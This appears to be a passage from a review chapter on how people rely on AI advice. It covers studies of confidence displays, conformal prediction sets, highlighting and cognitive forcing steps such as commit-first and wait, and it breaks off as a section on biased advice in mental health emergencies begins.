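When an answer contains no hedge or score, readers judge its accuracy poorly from the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the chance that a language model had correctly answered a multiple-choice question on an academic subject or a short trivia question. The models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' usual explanations, the figure was about 0.6, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

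The researchers also wrote versions of each answer that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But matched wording didn't make participants more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. Most had no expertise in the subjects. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the people predicting incomes, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which is probably why doubt helped them.

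### Prediction sets

A prediction set gives the operator alternatives as well as a reason for doubt. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One third of participants had no help, one third always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw conformal prediction sets, which were longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

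Conformal sets beat both the fixed lists and no help on all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Participants also followed the stated guarantee closely, choosing from the set 92% of the time when told that it contained the right answer 92% of the time.

But most of the benefit came when the set had only one item, meaning that the model was confident. The sets helped mainly by encouraging people to accept correct answers, and the trial is weaker evidence that they help people reject wrong ones. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, well above any group of participants. The model also did better than people on the task with names, though not on the photographs. Even on the photographs, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people with no help on some objects the model recognised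 poorly, such as batteries and bandages. The same could happen in medicine with an aortic tear, if the model rarely recognises one.

Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison by Babbar and colleagues (2022) because the experimenters chose images on which a single prediction would be wrong or the prediction sets would be short. Choosing images this way invalidates the coverage guarantee and favours the sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A set such as "heart attack or aortic tear" doesn't show which is more likely, but a physician deciding whether to give a blood thinner needs to know whether the chance of a tear is 3% or 30%.

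Even so, a set might be more useful to that physician than to someone naming an object, because the physician can order a test to distinguish the two diagnoses. The trial probably understates this benefit, since its participants could not order tests. A set also supplies the alternative that PaperTrail's users had to work out for themselves.

### Highlighted words and code

Highlighting is meant to direct a reader's doubt to the weakest part of an answer, but its value seems to depend heavily on what the highlights represent. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighting on AI-written code. Programmers finished faster when the highlights marked the parts they were likely to edit, and they preferred these highlights. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability brought no such benefit. A low probability may mean only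 that the model could have written the same code another way, not that a programmer will want to change it.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in uncertainty displays with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A third saw words with low token probabilities on a darker red background. A fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the AI's links or search the web.

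| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Opened a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas a warning should lower it. Readers may have taken the unhighlighted words as endorsed, like the participant in the U-Lens study who saw no need to verify an unmarked sentence. The scores for each step left agreement unchanged but made people much less likely to open a link, perhaps because the diagram made it look as if somebody had already done the checking.

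Other studies have found that highlighting can make people too doubtful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of improving reliance on language models. Highlighting was the only one that people rated below the ordinary answers on every measure of perception. The researchers suspect that it created too much uncertainty and made people less willing to take the AI's advice in general.

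### Whether lower confidence is a gain

An uncertainty display can also lower people's confidence in their own decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a study of 16 hospital staff, including 12 whose jobs involved planning shifts. The prototype predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant used three versions. One showed the forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band that was wider on less certain days, with a note explaining how to read it. The third also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out.

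Average confidence in decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. With the band and past forecasts it was 4.44, which was not reliably different from either. Participants were equally good at finding the days that needed a staffing change with all three versions, scoring between 0.94 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The study gives little sign that lower confidence helped the planners, either by correcting overconfidence or by leading them to do something useful, such as arranging extra cover. They were already finding nearly all the right days, and their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Many also misread the band, so much of the lost confidence probably came from confusion about the chart. When asked for the most uncertain day, some picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest, and average scores on the questions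 about uncertainty ranged from 0.28 to 0.50.

However, the questions only tested whether people could read the forecast. Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, so a planner who uses one to staff a ward should have some doubt about it. One participant said that high uncertainty about absences would prompt them to plan for extra staff. The study couldn't show whether such doubts improve staffing, partly because the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks. A trial could test this by measuring how often wards ended up short of nurses.

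There is a stronger case that people were overconfident in the experiment with medical questions. Without a display, participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.25 out of 5, although a third of those answers were wrong. Showing a score for the whole answer lowered this to 4.09, and showing scores for each step lowered it to 3.96. The lower ratings are arguably more realistic, but confidence fell by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. The displays therefore didn't help participants tell which answers to check, and those who saw scores for each step checked less despite being less confident.

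Lower confidence in their own judgement may even make people more likely to adopt the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence that people had before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting it when it conflicted with their own. This is only a correlation, but if it is causal, a display that makes physicians doubt their own judgement as much as the AI's could increase overreliance.

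### When the displayed confidence is wrong

If people take confidence displays seriously, a false one should mislead them. Warren and colleagues tested this by assigning displays regardless of whether the answer was right. Each of their 5,151 participants saw one chatbot exchange about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a display of high or low confidence, such as a percentage ("85%" or "30%"), a written label or a change in the chatbot's wording.

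On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label carried no information, but it affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and it did so equally for right and wrong answers. The effects of the label and of correctness were both small, and the experiment measured impressions rather than decisions.

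The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label. This loss of trust could protect people from later errors, or make them reject good advice from the same system. It also depends on people learning of the error, which in medicine may happen weeks later or never.

Some evidence suggests that the calibration of uncertainty displays affects behaviour. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so they were badly calibrated by design. Hedges on correct answers lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points. Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which a music recommender expressed confidence with varying accuracy. Accurate signals raised trust the most, without encouraging overreliance. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the AI's overconfident scores, as a real product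 might, and suggest this as one reason their displays didn't improve accuracy.

An overconfident display could be worse than none. Suppose a physician opens the source whenever an error seems more than 10% likely. If the screen shows 95% confidence for answers that are right only 75% of the time, the physician won't check any of them. Without the display, they might have checked some. A developer can correct consistent overconfidence, but an operator who sees few outcomes probably can't.

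### Whether people can use probabilities

A common objection to these displays is that people don't understand probabilities. The nurse-scheduling study supports this, as do Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users. Some users read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would make further checking seem pointless. Dreslin and Baweja describe a comparison by Dhami and colleagues (2025) in which intelligence analysts also interpreted both verbal and visual expressions of probability inconsistently.

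One option is to use frequencies, such as "right 8 times out of 10", which make clear what the number counts. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues in which a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance and made them less prone to confirmation bias. The results also depended on people's age and familiarity with statistics. Participants in the income experiment also saw frequencies and clearly responded to them, but this did not make them more accurate, which suggests that understanding the number was not their main problem.

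Training might also help, though a line of instructions doesn't seem to be enough. The planners misread the shaded band despite a note explaining it. They were better at finding most of the days with uncertain absences in the version with past forecasts, but everyone used that version last, so practice may explain the improvement. The participants who responded most sensibly to uncertainty, in the income and prediction-set experiments, had 20 practice cases and learned the right answer after every decision. Operators could practice in a similar way on old cases with known outcomes before using a display at work.

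A designer could instead show uncertainty only where it should change what the operator does. One participant in the nurse-scheduling study asked, "And the other question is, what do I do with the uncertainty??" A designer could answer that without a chart, using a message such as "up to four nurses may be absent on Monday, so plan one extra". Dreslin and Baweja describe a system by Schaekermann and colleagues (2020) that marked the cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing labels. Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than those with a conventional assistant, but how well they corrected the AI's labels depended on how relevant its arguments were.

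When an interface shows uncertainty for only some cases, operators may treat the rest as safe. The evidence on this is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw hedges on half the answers were no worse at catching unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. But highlighting individual words made people agree more with wrong answers. Designers of such interfaces should therefore test how operators handle the errors the display misses, as well as those it flags.

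## Cognitive forcing functions and the experiment that brought them to AI

An operator can ignore an evidence link or a confidence figure and still accept the AI's answer. A cognitive forcing function removes that option by making some step compulsory. The idea comes from engineering, where the step is usually physical and anyone can check that it has happened, but it is less clear what a designer can compel an operator to think.

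### From fuel caps to diagnosis

In engineering, a forcing function is a constraint that blocks an action until some condition holds. Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, give the example of cars that will not start unless the fuel cap is in place, so that nobody drives away with the nozzle still in the tank. They adopt three types from the psychologist Donald Norman, which a hospital's ordering system could also use:

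- An interlock makes actions happen in the right order. The system might refuse an order for a blood thinner until the physician has entered the blood pressure in both arms.
- A lock-in keeps an operation going so that nobody ends it too soon. The system might keep the chest-pain assessment open until every field has an entry.
- A lockout blocks a dangerous action. The system might refuse any blood thinner for a patient whose record shows an aortic tear.

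Norman illustrated forcing functions in a 1988 book on everyday objects. *The Design of Everyday Things* (2016), an entry on the US government website AHRQ PSNet, recommends the book as an introduction to design in patient safety.

Constraints also stop people from improvising in situations the designers did not foresee. If the patient's left arm is in a cast, the interlock above would block a drug he may need. Wan and Bolton therefore advise choosing the least restrictive constraint that prevents the error, and rank interlocks as the most restrictive of the three.

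Their analysis suggests why forcing steps for AI advice so often control the order of events. If an error consists only of actions that are also part of the correct procedure, blocking those actions would block the correct procedure too, so only an interlock will work. Accepting advice without thinking is this kind of error, because the physician clicks the same button after careful thought. The interface can't disable the button, but it can require another step before the click.

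Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, adapted the idea for diagnosis in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking, and proposes teaching clinicians to monitor their own reasoning and apply corrective rules. Some rules would apply to any decision, and others only to a specific, known thinking error. Unlike the fuel cap, these rules work only if the clinician remembers to use them.

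*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a later review, describes forcing functions of different strengths. Removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards makes one fatal mistake impossible there, "if this, then that" rules are weaker, and a nudge is weaker still. The review's forcing functions include checklists, ruling out the worst case, and standing rules that forbid a diagnosis until the clinician has excluded certain dangerous alternatives. Its other workplace strategies include planned time-outs in the operating room and "exposure control", which means forming an impression before hearing anyone else's. Some emergency physicians, for example, assess the patient before reading the nurse's notes, just as the commit-first step has users make their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

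The medical evidence for these steps was uneven. Croskerry and colleagues found no published examples for several of them, including standing rules and ruling out the worst case. Checklists had the best results, with fewer catheter infections and fewer deaths after surgery. But those checklists mainly ensure that staff carry out known procedures, which is easier than making someone notice that a diagnosis is wrong.

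O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a checklist meant to improve reasoning. Medical staff worked through ten online cases designed to mislead them. After each case, half of them had to complete the checklist on screen before they could continue. Its questions were whether they were sure, what information was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the group without it. Neither this difference nor the difference in time taken was statistically significant.

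The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because it ended with 76 usable participants instead of the 168 the researchers had wanted. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool, and some made safer plans with it even when their diagnosis did not improve. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the checklist. This is the basic weakness of applying forcing functions to thinking, because software can detect that someone ticked a box but not whether they thought about the item, while a car can detect directly whether its fuel cap is on.

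### Dual-process theory

The usual justification for cognitive forcing is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, takes little effort, and relies on associations and rules of thumb. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People use System 1 for most decisions, usually with good results. Experienced physicians depend on it when they recognise a disease at a glance.

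In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that examining each explanation takes more effort than people normally want to spend, so operators form a general impression, such as "this system is usually right", and apply it to every case. An explanation may strengthen that impression merely by being there. Designers who add explanations tend to assume that operators will examine each one and reject the advice when the reasoning is bad. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, a better explanation won't help much unless something also makes the operator read it analytically, which is the purpose of the forcing step.

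De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, questions two assumptions behind many versions of the theory. One is that people can reach certain answers only by deliberating, because System 1 can't produce them. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble, and can draw from a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a tray with 9 in 100. Many people choose the larger tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives them a 9% chance instead of 10%. The traditional account is that they needed System 2 to compare the proportions and didn't use it. De Neys reviews research on logic, morality and cooperation and finds no solid evidence that such answers require deliberation. Several large studies that restricted people's time or attention found small effects or none.

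The other assumption is about what makes a person switch from fast to slow thinking. If only System 2 can produce the right answer, it is hard to explain how someone still using System 1 would know they need to switch. De Neys concludes that the leading accounts of this switch don't work.

This matters to a designer because a forcing step is supposed to cause the switch. If nobody knows what causes it, the theory can't predict whether a 30-second wait will make a physician reconsider the diagnosis or check their messages. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a physician who deliberates will look for errors rather than reasons to agree.

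De Neys accepts that people sometimes think quickly and sometimes slowly, and a forcing step could work even if the theory behind it is wrong. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that commit-first could work for another reason, by reducing the effort needed to check the AI's answer. A physician who has already worked through the case needs almost no extra effort to compare the AI's diagnosis with their own, so they are more likely to notice a disagreement.

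### Types of forcing step

The table lists six steps, each with an example from the chest-pain case. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one encounters.

| Step | What the physician has to do | Main failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's | Anchoring |
| Wait | Wait 30 seconds for the AI's diagnosis to appear | Haste |
| Ask to see the advice | Press a button to reveal the diagnosis | Inattention |
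| Receive a partial explanation | Read the findings the AI considers important and work out what they imply | Inattention |
| Answer a question | Enter what the X-ray report states about the aorta | Inattention |
| Rule out an alternative | Explain why this is not an aortic tear | Anchoring |

Commit-first has the clearest rationale, since operators can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided on their own before seeing the AI's recommendation. But operators may become attached to their first answer and reject correct advice.

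A wait gives the operator time to form a hypothesis to compare with the advice, but it doesn't require them to form one. Asking to see the advice is supposed to make people read it more carefully because they chose to see it. It may also reduce underreliance, because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea.

The other three steps demand more specific thought. A partial explanation leaves the operator to draw the conclusion. A question can direct attention to a particular piece of evidence, but the designer has to know in advance which evidence matters. Ruling out an alternative has the same limitation, because a physician who has to rule out indigestion may never think of the aorta. If the operator must write out the reasons for ruling it out, this step also overlaps with written justification.

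Warnings and nudges differ from all six because the operator can ignore them. Wan and Bolton nevertheless count warnings, displays and training as "soft" forcing functions, and the scale in Croskerry and colleagues' review extends to nudges. A practical test is whether the operator can accept the advice without taking the step. The accuracy cues in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial were nudges by this test, because physicians could ignore them. A pop-up that closes with one click counts as a forcing function, but it is hardly stronger than a warning because closing it requires no thought about the case.

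### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the experiment that made cognitive forcing a standard idea in research on AI advice. They recruited 260 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. They excluded 49 people who kept trying to replace ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't report.

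Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. They made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients, so someone guessing would remove the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

The AI was simulated, and it identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and proposed replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was a low-carbohydrate food. For example, it might overlook the rice in a meal of chicken, rice and broccoli. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive participant could see that one was missing. It also showed four possible substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and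 flavour similarity for each.

There were six designs:

- No AI.
- Plain explanation, which showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.
- Plain explanation with uncertainty, which added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure.
- On demand, a forcing design in which participants had to click to see the suggestion.
- Update, a commit-first design in which participants made both choices and could revise them after seeing the suggestion.
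- Wait, a forcing design that showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. In designs that included the AI, its suggestions were wrong on three of the 12 questions. Like the main analysis, the table pools the two plain designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

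| Result | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing reduced agreement with its choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points and raised correct choices by 19. The share of people who made some other mistake barely changed, at 26% to 27%. So the people who stopped following the AI mostly seem to have found the right ingredient rather than just guessed.

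Even so, people without AI did much better on the same meals, scoring 49%. Wrong advice lowered scores by 41 points among users of the plain designs, and forcing recovered slightly less than half of that. The no-AI score is roughly the best that forcing can achieve, because it adds no information and only encourages people to use what they already know. If physicians working alone would recognise an aortic tear in one case out of ten, making them think for themselves can't help much in the other nine.

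Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference on either measure. The published averages suggest why. With the plain designs, people removed the right ingredient 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, which implies about 72% when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the three quarters of meals where the advice was good, which cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the other quarter. The 5-point drop is within the margin of error, so the true loss could be zero or twice as large.

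If those rates held for other AIs, forcing would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would prevent about two errors in every 100 cases and cause four or five. It could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice. On this task, though, people would have done best by accepting every suggestion, which would have given them the right ingredient 75% of the time.

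The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether committing, waiting or asking works best. With only about 130 decisions on wrong advice for each design that used the AI, it had little chance of detecting a difference. The on-demand result is also ambiguous, because participants could finish a question without looking at the suggestion, and anyone who skipped it avoided overreliance whether or not they thought harder.

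The task was low-stakes, and the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one non-critical task, but they expect the result to generalise because experts also rely on mental shortcuts. Later experiments on other tasks have given mixed results.

### Whether people disliked being forced

In their abstract, Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The detailed results support this less strongly. Average trust in the AI was 3.91 out of 5 with plain designs and 3.72 with forcing designs, and agreement with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently" was 3.78 and 3.62, but neither difference was statistically significant. People did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but they didn't find the task more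 difficult.

The case for a trade-off, in which making people think also makes them dislike the system, rests mainly on correlations. Higher trust and preference ratings went with worse performance when the AI's advice was wrong. This is weak evidence for the trade-off because it could happen even if the design had no effect on ratings. People who trust an AI more are likely to follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

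People might react more strongly to forcing designs in a busy workplace. Participants spent about 15 minutes on the whole study and saw a forcing design in at most two blocks of 13 questions. A physician who had to wait 30 seconds for advice 40 times a shift would lose 20 minutes, and would probably look for a way to avoid the wait.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers tend to look for more information and process it more deeply, while low scorers rely more on surface cues such as the reputation of the source. Buçinca and colleagues expected forcing to help high scorers more, which could widen the gap between people who already do well and those who don't. They measured the trait with four questions and split participants at the median score.

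| When the AI was wrong | High scorers: plain | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: plain | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

According to the abstract, forcing benefited high scorers more. They improved significantly on all three measures, whereas low scorers improved significantly only at removing the right ingredient. But on that measure low scorers gained 17 points, almost as much as the high scorers' 21. Also, a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially with only about 100 people in each.

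The clearest difference is in getting both choices right, and motivation may not fully explain it. Low scorers were worse at the task in general, removing the right ingredient in 44% of all meals compared with 67% for high scorers. Forcing can make people attempt a problem, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to solve it. Low scorers who rejected the AI's suggestion still had to find the best of about ten substitutes, which may have been the harder part.

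With the plain designs, people who scored high on enjoyment of effortful thinking caught no more of the AI's errors than low scorers did. An organisation therefore can't assume that thoughtful staff will check advice without being prompted. High scorers also trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones (3.56 compared with 3.89) and liked them less, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. The high-scoring half's dislike of the forcing designs was hard to detect in the sample as a whole.

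Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people with a low need for cognition, who could benefit from them and might not mind them. They also propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and avoid disturbing people when the advice is good, but the system would have to predict when forcing would help. If it relied on the AI's confidence, it would skip the step whenever the AI was confidently wrong.

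## Later tests of cognitive forcing: where it worked, where it failed and for whom

The meal experiment compared forcing steps with advice that appeared immediately. Later studies used other baselines, including no explanation, a different forcing step, and the same people's performance without the step, so what counts as "working" varies between studies. Some of the later steps reduced overreliance, but clear gains in overall accuracy over simply showing the advice are hard to find.

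### Deciding first, or asking for the advice

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared two ways of giving people AI advice on whether two faces belong to the same person, a judgment passport officers have to make. One interface showed the advice together with the faces, while the other held it back, and some people decided without ever seeing it. Holding back the advice showed some potential to reduce overreliance, but it increased underreliance because people rejected correct advice or never saw it. Overall performance neither improved nor declined. This is the same trade-off as between interfaces A and B in the worked example, and the researchers don't recommend either approach for every use.

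Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, looked more closely at what people do after committing to an answer. They asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra support. The table counts the first two answers.

| First answer, then second answer | AI wrong | AI right |
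|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right, then wrong | 94 | 62 |
| Wrong, then right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 264 | 281 |

These counts give an RSR of 54% (109 out of 203) and a RAIR of 42% (200 out of 481). When the AI was wrong, people who had first chosen the right answer gave it up almost half the time. People who had started with a wrong answer failed to adopt 281 correct AI suggestions, three times the number of right answers abandoned. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI alone would have scored 77.5%.

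Everyone in this experiment decided first, so it can't show whether doing so helped. It does show that commit-first leaves plenty of both errors.

It also shows that participants rarely recovered when they and the AI were both wrong, finding the right answer in only 19 of 283 such cases. This may be partly because agreement is reassuring. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. That is reasonable if the two opinions are independent. But if the physician and the AI both diagnose a heart attack because the pain came on suddenly, writing the diagnosis down first will only make the physician surer of it.

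The on-demand version, in which people have to ask for the advice, also failed to keep people willing to admit when they didn't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people had to request the advice or simply saw it. People with access answered more questions than people without it, but they were correct about a third as often and were nearly twice as confident.

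In medicine, "I don't know" often means ordering another test, so this is a serious loss. None of the advice in the experiments was good, so they can't show what people would have gained from asking for good advice. Still, hiding the advice behind a button seems to do little to help people who decide to press it.

### Partial explanations and compulsory questions

In *Cognitive forcing for better decision-making* (2025), De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations, which leave the operator to draw the conclusion, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. Partial explanations did better than no explanation but not better than full ones.

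The second comparison, between partial and full explanations, is the fairer test of cognitive forcing. A partial explanation differs from no explanation in two ways, since it supplies information and also makes people think. A full explanation supplies the information without the gap, so comparing it with a partial one better tests whether the gap helps. On this evidence, a designer who already shows full explanations has no strong reason to make them partial.

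Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested compulsory questions about an AI's plan. Systems that handle long tasks often list the steps they intend to take, and users can approve a bad plan as carelessly as a bad answer. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each one, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it, and rated how ready the work was. They then went through one of four procedures before giving a final rating and written feedback:

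- Assumptions: pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- What-if: choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both questions, one after the other.
- A "Proceed" button, with no question.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. People who answered the assumptions question overlooked these errors significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on a comparison between two forcing steps. Asking both questions was no better than asking one.

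A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It gives an odds ratio of 0.45 for accurate feedback with the assumptions question compared with the button, which would make the best procedure the worst. However, the adjusted order of all four procedures is the reverse of the unadjusted order. People also did worse on tasks with planted errors in the raw figures but better in the adjusted ones.

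A simple explanation would be that the adjusted model was predicting inaccurate feedback and somebody mislabelled the result. If so, the assumptions question roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, which would be one of the better results for cognitive forcing. Until someone checks, it is hard to count the experiment as evidence for or against cognitive forcing.

Even the advantage over the what-if questions may have little to do with the kind of thinking involved. GPT-4o had written a list of possible assumptions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A specific list can contain hints. A physician who is asked whether the AI assumed that the aorta was normal learns where to look, whatever kind of reasoning the designer intended.

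Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one. The four procedures did not differ significantly in workload.

In the third stage of their experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested compulsory reflection. One group received questions written by the AI to make them reconsider its suggestion, and another had to enter how confident they were. Neither group's accuracy improved significantly, but each group had 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the questions. Showing the AI's confidence did improve accuracy. The researchers count this as cognitive forcing, but it is better described as an uncertainty display because users can ignore a confidence figure. Their report is also inconsistent about which explanations improved accuracy, since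 it was text explanations according to the abstract but visual ones according to the results section.

### Forcing when the AI writes text

In all these tests the user either answered a question or judged a finished piece of work. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied people who had to write the text themselves. The 34 participants, all employees of a large company, were asked to answer colleagues' questions about topics such as maternity leave and travel policy. Each question came with the relevant company document and an AI-written reply. Half of the replies were hallucinations, meaning here that they sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

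Each person completed eight tasks, four with a support feature and four without, so the study compared the same people under both conditions. One group had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. Another had to read the document before seeing the question. A third saw highlighting on the passages most similar to the AI's reply, which was intended to help them check it but didn't require them to do anything.

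The researchers scored each final reply on six yes-or-no questions about its faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Hallucinations lowered the average score from 5.77 to 4.34, and none of the three features significantly reduced this drop. This isn't strong evidence against forcing, because most people were already rejecting the bad text. They used some of the AI's wording in 92% of tasks when the AI's reply was good and in only 13% when it was a hallucination. With so little overreliance to prevent, even an effective feature's benefit would have been hard to detect in 272 tasks.

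The cases where people did use bad text are more informative than the averages. One employee, asked to write a reply before seeing the AI's, wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's reply, they replaced their own with its false claim that the customer must sign up for benefits with a new employer. Marcoccia and colleagues measured the same shift away from "I don't know", and here it happened even though the employee had to write an answer first.

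Other people kept both answers. In a question about booking a hotel for a personal trip, the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the company credit card. One final reply repeated this, then added the correct instruction to pay with a personal card. Someone writing a report can include both answers in this way, while someone choosing between two diagnoses has to drop one. Commit-first may encourage people to keep both, because it leaves them with two finished texts that are easy to combine. A clinical note containing both diagnoses would be worse than either accuracy measure would show, because the next reader would have to guess which one the writer believed.

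### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

The clearest failure of cognitive forcing comes from decisions about whether to send medical help or the police to a person in a mental health crisis. An earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested these decisions with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Neither group's decisions were biased without AI advice. When a biased AI gave advice, both groups chose the police more often if the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man.

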